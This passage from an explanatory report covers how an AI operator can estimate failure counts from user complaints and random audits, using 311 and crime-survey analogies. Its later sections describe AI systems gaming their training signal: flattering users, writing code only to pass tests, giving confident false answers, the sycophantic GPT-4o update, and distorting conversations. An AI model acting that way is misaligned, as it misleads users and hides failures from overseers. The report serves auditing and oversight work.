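where 0.017 is the sampling error from the running example. If the operator will tolerate a relative error of at most L, it should audit again after

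t = (L² − 0.017) / s²

months. The table shows the result for a limit of 25%.

| Typical monthly change in the reporting rate | Months until the next audit |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 18 |
| 10% | 4.6 |
| 20% | 1.1 |

A larger audit postpones the next one only slightly. With a monthly drift of 10%, doubling the audit from 4,000 to 8,000 outputs extends the interval from 4.6 to 5.2 months. Spreading the reviews out works better. If the operator audits 1,000 outputs every month and gives recent audits more weight, the relative error of the reporting rate stays between about 13% and 17%. With 4,000 outputs every four months, it rises to about 23% before each new audit.

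A new operator won't know s. It can estimate it from successive audits k months apart, with reporting rates r₁ and r₂:

s² ≈ [(ln(r₂/r₁))² − squared relative sampling errors of r₁ and r₂] / k

A single pair of audits gives only a rough value, so the first few should be close together.

The formula covers only gradual drift, so the operator should also audit after events that could cause a sudden jump, such as releasing a new model, changing the feedback form for everyone or attracting a lot of press coverage. If it has kept the outputs, it can draw this sample from the days just before and after the change. It can investigate short faults the same way. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's Codex lead said the company had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance from GPT-5.5 in Codex (Editor J, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*). A monthly sample of 4,000 outputs would include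 only about 270 from two such days.

The remaining reason to audit early is that the two projections disagree enough to change a decision. If the operator would withdraw a model at 30,000 failures but keep it at 20,000, it should audit before deciding. Otherwise, it can wait for the next scheduled audit.

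## When user groups and task types report at different rates

A projection between audits can be wrong even if each user's willingness to complain stays the same. Some users report far more of the failures they encounter than others do, so the overall reporting rate depends on which users encounter the failures. If users who rarely complain start to encounter a larger share of the failures, that rate falls.

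### The overall rate as a weighted average

If group g has F_g failures and reports a share r_g of them, the overall reporting rate is

r = (F₁ × r₁ + F₂ × r₂ + …) / F = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

where F is the total number of failures and w_g = F_g / F is the group's share of them.

Suppose that, in the running example, developers report 10% of their failures and casual users report 1%. One third of the failures occur among developers, so the overall reporting rate is 1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 1% = 4%. A free mobile app then attracts many casual users while some developers leave. The developers' share of failures falls to one ninth, and the overall rate becomes 1/9 × 10% + 8/9 × 1% = 2%.

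| | Developers | Casual users | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures in the audited month | 6,667 | 13,333 | 20,000 |
| Confirmed complaints in the audited month | 667 | 133 | 800 |
| Failures in the later month | 2,222 | 17,778 | 20,000 |
| Confirmed complaints in the later month | 222 | 178 | 400 |

Dividing the later month's 400 confirmed complaints by the old rate of 4% gives 10,000 failures, half the true number, although nobody changed their behaviour. An operator that knows both groups' rates can project each group separately and avoid the error:

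222 / 0.10 + 178 / 0.01 = 2,220 + 17,800 ≈ 20,000

Each confirmed complaint from a developer represents 10 failures, and each one from a casual user represents 100. The developers' share of confirmed complaints also drops from 83% to 56%, which is a warning sign.

The weights are shares of failures, which can differ a lot from shares of outputs. If developers produce a sixth of the outputs, weighting by outputs gives an overall rate of 2.5% for the audited month instead of 4%.

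With two groups, the change in the overall reporting rate equals the change in one group's share of failures times the difference between the two groups' reporting rates. Here that is (1/9 − 1/3) × 9 percentage points, or −2 points. Unequal reporting rates therefore don't distort the projected total as long as each group's share of failures stays the same.

### Stable, shifting and hidden mixes

When the mix is stable, the overall reporting rate gives the right total number of failures but the wrong split between groups, as it did for the four kinds of failure earlier. In the audited month, it would put about 16,700 failures among developers instead of 6,667, and about 3,300 among casual users instead of 13,333.

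When the mix of failures shifts between groups that the operator can observe, only separate reporting rates for each group give the right total. Even these rates become inaccurate if reporting varies within a group and the mix inside that group changes. Suppose a tenth of casual users' failures happen to people who check answers against other sources. These people report 5.5% of their failures and other casual users report 0.5%, for an average of 1%. If the checkers' share of failures halves, the average drops to 0.75%, and an estimate of casual users' failures that still assumes 1% will be 25% too low. The operator won't notice the error if it has no record of who checks answers.

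| Mix of failures | Projection from the overall rate | Projection from group rates | New random audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Right total, wrong split | Right | Right |
| Shifts between observed groups | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Shifts within observed groups | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

"Right" here means right on average, apart from sampling error. The estimates that combine complaints with a new audit belong in the last column too.

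### Reporting speed in New York

Liu and colleagues measured how much reporting differs between groups in New York, using repeat reports to the 311 line about the same street tree.

Suppose residents report a damaged tree independently of each other, at an average rate of λ reports a day. The number of reports in t days then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and the average wait for the first report is 1/λ. Nobody can measure that wait directly because nobody knows when the damage occurred. But when reports arrive at a constant rate, the expected wait for the next one is the same at any moment. The researchers could therefore start counting at the first report, leave that report out, and stop when the city inspected or worked on the tree, or after 100 days at most:

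λ ≈ number of later reports / total days of observation

If 100 trees are observed for 10 days each and receive 50 later reports, λ is 0.05 a day and the average wait for a first report is 20 days. Including the 100 first reports would triple λ and cut the estimated wait to under 7 days. That would be wrong because every tree in the log has a first report by definition, while trees that nobody reported are missing from it.

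When the count ends may depend on the reports so far, for instance if the city inspects sooner after several calls, but the analyst can't use later reports to choose the end, because stopping just before each second report would always give a count of zero.

Liu and colleagues started from 223,416 requests made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. The parks department recorded duplicates only for the 63% of requests that it inspected. After removing uninspected requests, repeat reports by the same caller, and some faulty records, they had 81,638 incidents. They fitted a regression of λ on the type of problem, the state of the tree and the neighbourhood. They also allowed for incidents that could never draw a second report, such as a personal request for pruning, and estimated their share at 66%.

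| Average delay before the first report | Manhattan | Queens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The type of problem affects reporting speed much more than the borough does. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents also reported faster. Across about 949,000 requests in Chicago, reporting speed again varied a lot between neighbourhoods, though some of the demographic patterns were different.

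These figures measure how quickly people report problems, whereas a reporting rate is the share of problems they report. If a problem lasts T days, the chance that anyone reports it before it ends is 1 − e^(−λT). Over 30 days, residents would report nearly every hazardous tree in both boroughs, but only 24% of root and sidewalk problems in Manhattan and 13% in Queens. A twofold difference in speed therefore has little effect on the share reported when problems last until someone calls, but a large effect when most end unreported. An AI response is more like the second case, since the user may read it once and move on.

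Liu and colleagues tested the estimates on Tropical Storm Isaias, which reached New York around noon on August 4, 2020. Its arrival gave an approximate start time for damage reported over the next ten days. When they sorted incidents into 30 bins by predicted delay, the bins' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.20 for individual incidents. Even a good model should have a low correlation for individual incidents, because waiting times vary so much by chance. The test supports the estimated differences between groups, but it doesn't cover damage that nobody reported within ten days.

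The method could work for AI outputs that many people see independently, such as a generated product summary on a shopping site, but it is of little use for private chats.

### Floods and cold flats

*A Bayesian Spatial Model To Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024) uses geography instead of duplicate reports to correct for under-reporting. If residents report flooding in every neighbourhood around one with no reports, that neighbourhood probably flooded too. The model's main assumptions are that floods are correlated between adjacent areas, that nobody reports a flood that did not happen, and that the chance of a report depends only on an area's demographic characteristics.

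For the first assumption they use an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each area i has a state A_i of +1 if it flooded and −1 if it did not, and

P(A_i = 1 | neighbours) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2(θ₀ + θ₁ × sum of neighbours' states)])

where θ₀ sets how common floods are and θ₁ how strongly neighbours resemble each other. For Hurricane Ida in 2021, the estimate of θ₁ was 0.15. Changing one neighbour from dry to flooded then multiplies the odds of a flood by about 1.8.

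The researchers fitted the model to reports from roughly the first four hours and predicted which of the city's 2,221 census tracts would report flooding later that week. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a tract with a later report above one without, so guessing would score 50%. A version that assumed equal reporting rates scored 68.2%, and one that allowed unequal rates scored 68.0%. Two simpler methods scored 62.9% and 64.7%. The prediction test therefore does little to show whether rates are equal, although the unequal version did slightly better on a second measure. The choice still affects who gets help. When each version picked 100 tracts without reports for inspection, the unequal version served non-white residents and people without a high school diploma more closely in proportion to their share of the population.

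An AI operator could treat similar prompts as neighbours. But similar prompts often come from similar users, and if none of them complain, the model's estimate of failures will be low. The operator would also have to use only confirmed complaints, because most complaints in the running example are unfounded.

In *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) use another method to separate how often problems occur from how often people report them. They assume that a building's age, size and construction determine whether its heating fails, while the neighbourhood's social characteristics determine whether a tenant calls. In their model, neighbourhoods with more Black residents reported heating failures more readily, and those with higher rents or more voters did so less readily. For street trees, Liu and colleagues found slower reporting in areas with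 more Black residents and faster reporting where more people vote.

Tenants may report heating problems differently from tree problems. The heating result may also be partly an artefact. If landlords maintain otherwise similar buildings less well in some neighbourhoods, the extra failures will appear in the model as greater willingness to call. Either way, an operator should not assume that users who readily report bad code also readily report bad medical advice.

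### Crimes reported to the police

Crime surveys measure reporting rates more directly, because interviewers also ask victims whether the police found out. This amounts to the overlap estimator. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives these figures for the United States.

| Offence | Estimated number in 2024 | Reported to police |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motor vehicle theft | 841,120 | 75.0% |
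| Robbery | 642,150 | 73.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,341,950 | 69.1% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 1,609,650 | 40.7% |
| Simple assault | 4,126,640 | 40.4% |
| Other theft | 10,618,790 | 25.4% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 560,890 | 23.6% |

Weighting these rates by the number of offences reproduces the published averages of 47.9% for violent crime and 30.5% for property crime. Motor vehicle thefts make up 6% of the property crimes in the survey but 16% of those reported to the police, so police records overstate their share.

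The number of crimes can change a lot without the mix of crimes changing. Between 2020 and 2024, the estimated number of violent crimes rose by 46%, but applying the 2024 reporting rates to the 2020 offences still gives an average of 47.5%. A projection from the overall reporting rate would therefore have stayed accurate despite the increase.

Reporting rates for single offences can be erratic. From 2023 to 2024, the share of robberies reported to the police rose from 42% to 73%, while the share for rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%. Tapp and Coen describe both changes as statistically significant, but it seems unlikely that victims' behaviour changed so much, and in opposite directions, within a year. Only half of the usual sample answered the old questionnaire in 2024, because the other half tested a new one. At 2.2 robberies per 1,000 people, the 109,341 respondents who answered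 the old questionnaire would have described at most about 240 robberies.

The new questionnaire also changes the denominator of the reporting rate. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) puts property crime in 2024 at 18.4 million offences using the new version. Without vandalism, which the old total did not include, the figure is about 17.0 million, compared with 13.1 million from the old version. If the police received the same number of reports, the change of questionnaire alone would lower the reporting rate from 30.5% to about 23%. Running both versions in the same year reveals this effect, and an AI operator that revises its standard for failures can likewise apply the old and new standards over the same period.

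Comparing the survey with police records is even less reliable. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that violent crime fell by 9.3% in 2025, whereas Truman and Tapp's survey count of roughly the same offences fell by 24%. CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* reports that aggravated assault fell by 7.2% in the police figures and 31% in the survey. If both were exact, the reporting rate for aggravated assault would have risen by about a third, from 69% to over 90%. Sampling error and differences in coverage are more plausible explanations.

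### Estimating a rate for each group

The simplest remedy is to use the audit to calculate a separate reporting rate for each group. The operator must define the groups the same way for complaints and audited outputs. Suppose developers produce a sixth of the outputs. A random sample of 4,000 outputs should then contain about 27 failures from developers and 53 from casual users. If reviewers check every complaint, the relative error is about 19% for the developers' reporting rate and 14% for the casual users'.

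Projecting the later month group by group has a relative error of about 14%, compared with 12% for projecting from the overall rate. This increase is small compared with the error of one half that the group-by-group projection removes. Auditors would have to review about 630 more outputs from developers to estimate the developers' rate as precisely as the casual users'.

Splitting the data further soon requires far more reviews. Two user groups, five task types and four languages make 40 cells. The audit's 80 failures would average two per cell, for a relative error of about 70%, and about five cells would have no failures. Finding 40 failures in each cell would take about 80,000 reviews, even if failures were spread evenly. Partial pooling can help with sparse cells, within the limits described earlier.

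The operator should therefore split the data only where reporting rates probably differ and the mix of users or tasks is likely to change. It may need to split by both user group and task type. If developers complain more only because broken code is easy to notice, casual users who start coding will complain more too, and reporting rates estimated by user group alone would be wrong. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *BJS Releases Reporting to Police by Type of Crime* announces a similar two-way breakdown, by offence and by where the victim lives.

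A statistical model can replace the separate cells. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, used 11,145 incidents from the US crime survey to estimate how the chance that the police learn of a violent crime depends on the victim, the offender, any injury or weapon and the place. They then applied the model to about 3.3 million police records and added up the weights:

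estimated number of offences = sum of 1 / (estimated reporting rate) over all police records

This is the group-by-group projection with a separate rate for each record. The researchers estimated that police learn of about half of violent offences and that about one in five leads to an arrest.

The calculation requires that crimes with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of being reported in both sources. It fails if people in some places trust their local police less and the model doesn't include that. It also misses any kind of crime that nobody reports, because there are no records to weight. The lowest estimated reporting rates were about 5%, for some sex offences, so each such record counted as 20 offences. The model predicted only moderately well which crimes the police learned of. This doesn't bias the total if the average rate for each kind of crime is right, but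 the mix of crimes within a kind could still shift in ways the records don't show.

An AI operator can't copy the first step directly, because the running example's audit contains only about three failures with a complaint. It can instead fit a logistic regression that distinguishes confirmed complaints from audited failures. Among failures with characteristics z, the expected number of confirmed complaints is r(z) × F(z), and the expected number of audited failures is ψ × F(z), where ψ is the sampling fraction. The unknown F(z) cancels:

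r(z) = ψ × (odds that a record comes from the complaint list)

Overall, the odds are 800 to 80, which gives 0.004 × 10 = 4%. The regression lets this rate vary with language, task and user group at once. But it assumes a particular form for their effects, and 80 audited failures are enough to estimate only a few of them.

### Testing whether two groups report equally

Before splitting the data, an operator may want to check whether two groups' reporting rates differ at all. It can compare the logarithms of the two rates. If reviewers check all complaints and failures are rare, the variance of the difference is approximately

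1/f₁ + 1/f₂ + 1/C₁ + 1/C₂

where f is the number of audited failures in each group and C is the number of confirmed complaints.

Suppose the audit finds 27 failures among developers and 53 among casual users. Multiplying by 250 gives 6,750 and 13,250 failures in the month, so the estimated reporting rates are 667/6,750 = 9.9% and 133/13,250 = 1.0%. Their ratio is 9.8. The logarithm of the ratio is 2.29, with a standard error of √(1/27 + 1/53 + 1/667 + 1/133) = 0.25. The logarithm is therefore about nine standard errors from zero, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 6 to 16.

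Smaller differences are harder to detect. The table shows the chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the overall rate is 4% and one third of failures occur among developers. The last column shows how far a projection from the overall rate would fall short if the developers' share of failures then dropped to one ninth.

| Developers' rate relative to casual users' | 4,000 outputs audited | 16,000 outputs audited | Shortfall in the projection |
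| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 37% | 83% | 10% |
| 2 times | 80% | over 99% | 17% |
| 3 times | 99% | over 99% | 27% |

The smaller audit would usually miss a ratio of 1.5 between the rates, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that they are equal. But if the ratio were 1.5, even a large change in the mix would cause an error of only about 10%, which is less than the projection's sampling error.

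The overlap between complaints and the audit is a much weaker test. If users reported three of the 80 audited failures and all three reports came from developers, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 3.6%. If the true reporting rates are 10% and 1%, this test finds a significant difference only about 40% of the time.

Both tests treat complaints as independent, so a few users who complain constantly can make a difference look more certain than it is. Testing many groups will also produce false alarms. In a related analysis, Boxer and colleagues tested whether each small area in New York made fewer calls than expected, given the size of its buildings and the length of their heating problems. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged areas to 5%. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the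 next smallest with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on.

### Who gets repairs first

An operator that ranks repairs by complaints will favour users who complain. In the audited month of the running example, developers send five times as many confirmed complaints as casual users but experience half as many failures.

Liu and colleagues show how such differences affect city services. For trees in the highest risk category, the median time from damage to repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. Slow reporting was only part of the reason. Residents of the Bronx reported such trees quickly, but the city was slow to deal with them. The researchers suggest proactively inspecting areas with low reporting rates and prioritizing incidents that probably went unreported for a long time.

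An AI operator can similarly rank repairs by estimated failures, weighted by severity, instead of by complaints. The estimates are noisy for groups that seldom complain. Three confirmed complaints from casual users suggest 300 failures, but the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 880 even if the 1% reporting rate is exact. A larger audit of casual users' outputs would help more than waiting for further complaints. Failure rate is also a fair criterion. In the example, 4% of developers' outputs fail, compared with 1.6% of casual users', so developers could argue that they are worse served.

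Fixing the most reported failures first also makes later projections too optimistic. Suppose engineers eliminate three quarters of the developers' failures and none of the casual users'. Total failures fall by 25%, from 20,000 to 15,000, but confirmed complaints fall from 800 to 300. At the old reporting rate of 4%, 300 complaints imply 7,500 failures, so the operator believes it has eliminated more than 60% of the original failures.

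## Failures that users do not notice or that please them

Using a separate reporting rate for each group accounts for changes in the mix of users, but only if people report enough failures of every kind, and they hardly ever report some kinds. Someone who receives a flattering answer, or a false one that sounds right, usually has no reason to complain. Training a system on user approval can make such answers more common.

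### Four steps from failure to complaint

A failure leads to a complaint only if the user notices it, minds it, blames the system for it and takes the trouble to report it. The reporting rate is therefore the product of four shares, each measured among the failures that passed the previous step:

r = share noticed × share minded × share blamed on the system × share reported

The table splits three reporting rates this way. The rates for ignored instructions and fabricated facts are close to the earlier estimates, but the individual shares and the whole row for flattery are invented.

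| | Noticed | Minded | Blamed on the system | Reported | Reporting rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored instructions | 70% | 50% | 80% | 25% | 7% |
| Fabricated facts | 5% | 100% | 80% | 25% | 1% |
| Flattery | 10% | 1% | 40% | 25% | 0.01% |

If one share is close to zero, so is the reporting rate. A bigger feedback button affects only the last step, so even if everyone who blamed the system for flattery reported it, the reporting rate would rise only to 0.04%.

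Behaviour that a system acquires by gaming its training signal often has a reporting rate near zero. Most users welcome flattery. Code written only to pass the tests looks finished, and if it breaks weeks later on new data, the user may blame the data. A confident false answer reads like a true one. The low reporting rate is partly a selection effect. Users give low ratings when they notice a fault and dislike it, so training on ratings tends to remove those faults and leave the ones that users miss or enjoy.

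Suppose the operator revises its written standard to count flattery as a failure, and another 20,000 of the month's million outputs fail for this reason. At a reporting rate of 0.01%, users will submit about two justified complaints about flattery. The operator estimates the number of failures by dividing the complaints by 0.0001, so each complaint adds 10,000 to the estimate. In about one month in seven, users would by chance submit no such complaints, and the estimate would be zero. Even if the operator knew the reporting rate exactly, two complaints would be compatible with anything from about 2,400 to 72,000 failures.

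Small errors and small changes in behaviour also have large effects. If reviewers wrongly confirm three of the 1,200 unfounded complaints as flattery, the estimate rises from 20,000 to 50,000. If a news story about flattering chatbots raises the share of users who mind flattery from 1% to 3%, complaints triple. A rise from 50% to 52% would increase complaints by only 4%.

### How often users react

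In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the public collection described earlier. The models found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failures were visible in another 12% and mixed in the remaining 9%.

Users may have noticed some of the 79% of failures that had no overt sign. Most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no chance to object in the chat. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign. The most common pattern was a conversation that stopped without a resolution. Some of those users probably noticed the failure and left, and others may have got what they needed.

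The labels are also uncertain. Two models agreed well (kappa 0.84) when they worked from the same short reports on each conversation, but less well (0.62) when they read the conversations themselves, and even when they agree, the label can be wrong.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were again invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so none could have objected to them.

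Potts and Sudhof found in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) that how readily users react may depend on their skill. A model graded how skilfully people used the chatbot in about 21,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 to 2025. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those without an overt sign | 85.6% | 22.1% |
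| Conversations with a failure and an overt sign | 3.5% | 50% |

An operator that counted only overt signs of failure would conclude that the most skilled users had failures 14 times as often as the least skilled, although the actual ratio was 2.7. Skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. However, the comparison is partly circular, because the model rated users as more skilled if they repeatedly refined answers and less skilled if they passively accepted them, and users who push back make failures visible.

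### Students' ratings of failed conversations

Users may notice a failure and still give a good rating. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that lets users submit a ChatGPT conversation with its purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. Over two weeks, 25 students submitted 194 usable conversations. The researchers counted a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated an unmet goal. They found 45 failures and reported a failure rate of 23.1%.

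| | Conversations | Mean rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No failure observed | 149 | 4.54 |
| Factual error | 7 | 3.57 |
| Dissatisfaction for unclear reasons | 11 | 3.18 |
| Misinterpreted request | 15 | 2.80 |
| Repeated attempts without a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |

The two remaining failures each had a rating of 4. Students gave a rating of 1 or 2 to only 12 conversations (6.2% of the total), so at least 33 of the 45 failures got a 3 or higher, even though the students had indicated that something was wrong. If a thumbs-down corresponds to a 1 or 2, at most 27% of the 45 failures would have received a thumbs-down.

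The sample is too small to show that students were more lenient about factual errors than about misinterpreted requests. The difference of 0.77 points has a standard error of about 0.45, so it could be due to chance. Low ratings also helped define the failures, which partly explains why failed conversations have lower ratings.

The 23.1% figure is neither a prevalence nor a reporting rate, because the students chose which conversations to submit and a failure they didn't notice could not enter the count. Ojewale and colleagues call the seven factual errors a lower bound. They suggest that a future version could also collect a random sample of conversations, so that researchers can compare its failure rate with that of the submitted ones.

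### Fewer complaints about a worse system

Suppose that 10,000 of the 20,000 failures in the original running example are obvious and 10,000 are plausible, and that users report 7% of the obvious ones and 1% of the plausible ones. The developer then trains the system on user approval, which halves the obvious failures to 5,000 but increases the plausible ones to 25,000. The last column of the table assumes that the training also makes plausible failures harder to spot.

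| | Before training | After training | After training, harder to spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious failures | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Plausible failures | 10,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Reporting rate for plausible failures | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Confirmed complaints | 800 | 600 | 475 |
| Projection from the overall rate of 4% | 20,000 | 15,000 | 11,900 |
| Projection for each kind at its old rate | 20,000 | 30,000 | 17,500 |
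| Actual failures | 20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

After training, complaints fall by at least a quarter while failures rise by half. Projecting each kind of failure separately gives the right total if the two reporting rates stay the same. If plausible failures become harder to spot, even the separate projections wrongly suggest that the system has improved. In either case, a new audit of 4,000 outputs would find about 120 failures, up from 80 before training.

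Training on approval can have this effect because turning an obvious failure into a plausible one prevents 0.06 complaints on average, six times as many as fixing a plausible failure.

### The GPT-4o update

Before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, safety tests, hands-on checks by internal experts and an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

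Assigning users at random makes the groups in an A/B test similar, but the two versions can still fail in different ways. If a new version's failures are more flattering, users will report fewer of them, so that version can get better ratings while failing more often. A random audit would avoid this problem only if its written standard covered flattery. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so a standard based on them would have covered it.

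The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, it could clearly see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback may have helped expose the problem, though OpenAI doesn't explain how much it contributed.

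OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the A/B test or for the share of sycophantic answers. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much the prevalence or the reporting rate changed. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Conversations that users liked and later regretted

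Anthropic's study of disempowerment (Sharma and colleagues) provides some evidence that immediate and later judgements differ. Its main sample contains conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. After the filtering described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of potential harm. In reality distortion, the assistant could lead users to false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that someone is persecuting them. In value judgement distortion, users leave moral judgements to the assistant. In action distortion, they let it make personal decisions or write messages that they send unchanged.

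The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table combines these ratings with the frequencies Anthropic gives for the main sample.

| | Severe potential | Share of thumbs-up, moderate or severe potential | Share of thumbs-up, signs of actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
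| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Action distortion | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Users who came to believe something false and appeared to act on it still rated the conversation well, presumably because they never noticed the failure. The low ratings in the last column are less surprising than they look, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of actual harm, and users who regretted a decision had noticed the failure.

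A high share of thumbs-up ratings doesn't prove that few users complain. Suppose users rate 1% of ordinary conversations and 3% of distorting ones, and that a fifth of the ratings are negative for ordinary conversations and a tenth for distorting ones. The distorting conversations then have better ratings but also a higher complaint rate, 0.3% against 0.2%. To calculate a reporting rate, Anthropic would have to compare the ratings with a random sample of conversations from the same period. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked something other than the distorting answer.

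The frequencies of severe cases are approximate. Over 95% of the model's verdicts were within one level of a human rating, but labelling a moderate case severe is an error of only one level. Moderate reality distortion occurred in about one in 245 conversations. If the model mistakenly labelled a tenth that number severe, those errors would make up about half of the cases it labelled severe.

Moderate and severe cases became more common among the rated conversations during the year. This could be true of all conversations, or, as Sharma and colleagues point out, the mix of feedback could have changed. If models made fewer basic mistakes, users would have submitted less feedback about them, and distorting conversations would make up a larger share of the feedback.

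Training on preferences does not necessarily make the problem worse. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected the one the model scored highest from increasingly large sets of these answers. The share of disempowering answers among those selected did not change substantially as the sets grew. Anthropic had trained this preference model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so the result may not hold for training on raw thumbs-up data.

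### What users know and auditors don't

Auditors can miss failures too, because they often don't know what the user wanted or what happened afterwards. One student in the study by Ojewale and colleagues found that ChatGPT had taken some section numbers from an older edition of a text. Another sent 16 follow-up messages and gave a rating of 4, but noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate. Nothing in that transcript pointed to a failure. Auditors can also easily overlook misinterpreted requests, since a response can look good even when it answers the wrong question. Model judges have a similar weakness, as the tests with user comments showed.

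Some failures become apparent only later. In Anthropic's study, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". An auditor who saw only the draft might have passed it. The researchers could identify such cases only if the user returned to the same conversation, so they think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low.

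To find failures like these, the operator can randomly sample outputs and ask the users who received them what they wanted and, some weeks later, whether the result held up. This doesn't rely on users to complain, although those who reply may differ from those who don't. Users who still believe a false answer can't report it, so experts also have to check the facts.

Rare complaints can still reveal a gap in the standard auditors use. If the standard doesn't cover flattery, auditors will pass every flattering answer, however many they read. Two complaints a month about flattery are too few to show how often it happens, but they are enough reason to add it to the standard.

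### When to rely on audits alone

An operator should stop projecting a category from complaints if there are too few of them. If reviewers check every complaint and failures are rare, the error of a projection is roughly

(relative error)² ≈ 1/C₁ + 1/C₂ + 1/f

where C₁ is the number of confirmed complaints in the audited month, C₂ is the number in the later month and f is the number of failures in the audit. This table assumes the same number of complaints in both months.

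| | Confirmed complaints per month | Failures in the audit | Relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored instructions | 624 | 36 | 18% |
| Fabricated facts | 100 | 40 | 21% |
| Flattery | 2 | 80 | about 100% |

With a limit of 25%, the operator can project the first two categories but not flattery. A larger audit would not help, because almost all of the error comes from the complaints.

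Even with enough complaints, the operator should not reuse a reporting rate from before the system was trained on user ratings or complaints, because the training may have changed how noticeable the failures are. The operator should also check whether outputs with the failure draw fewer complaints of any kind than sound outputs do. If so, total complaints will fall as the failure becomes more common.

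The operator can also test the first step directly. After the complaint window closes, it can show each user a failure that auditors found in their conversations and ask whether they had noticed it. If none of 100 users say they had, the share who notice is probably below 3%, by the rule of three. The true share may be lower than the answers suggest, because some people will say in hindsight that they noticed.

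Relying on audits alone can require reviewing many conversations. Estimating the rate of a failure that occurs in one in 1,300 conversations, with a relative error of 25%, takes a random sample of about 21,000. Common failures require far fewer. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development. Estimating a rate of 8% with the same precision takes only about 180 conversations. However, that sample would measure a broader category in a single subject area, so the operator would still have to sample the other areas to estimate the total.
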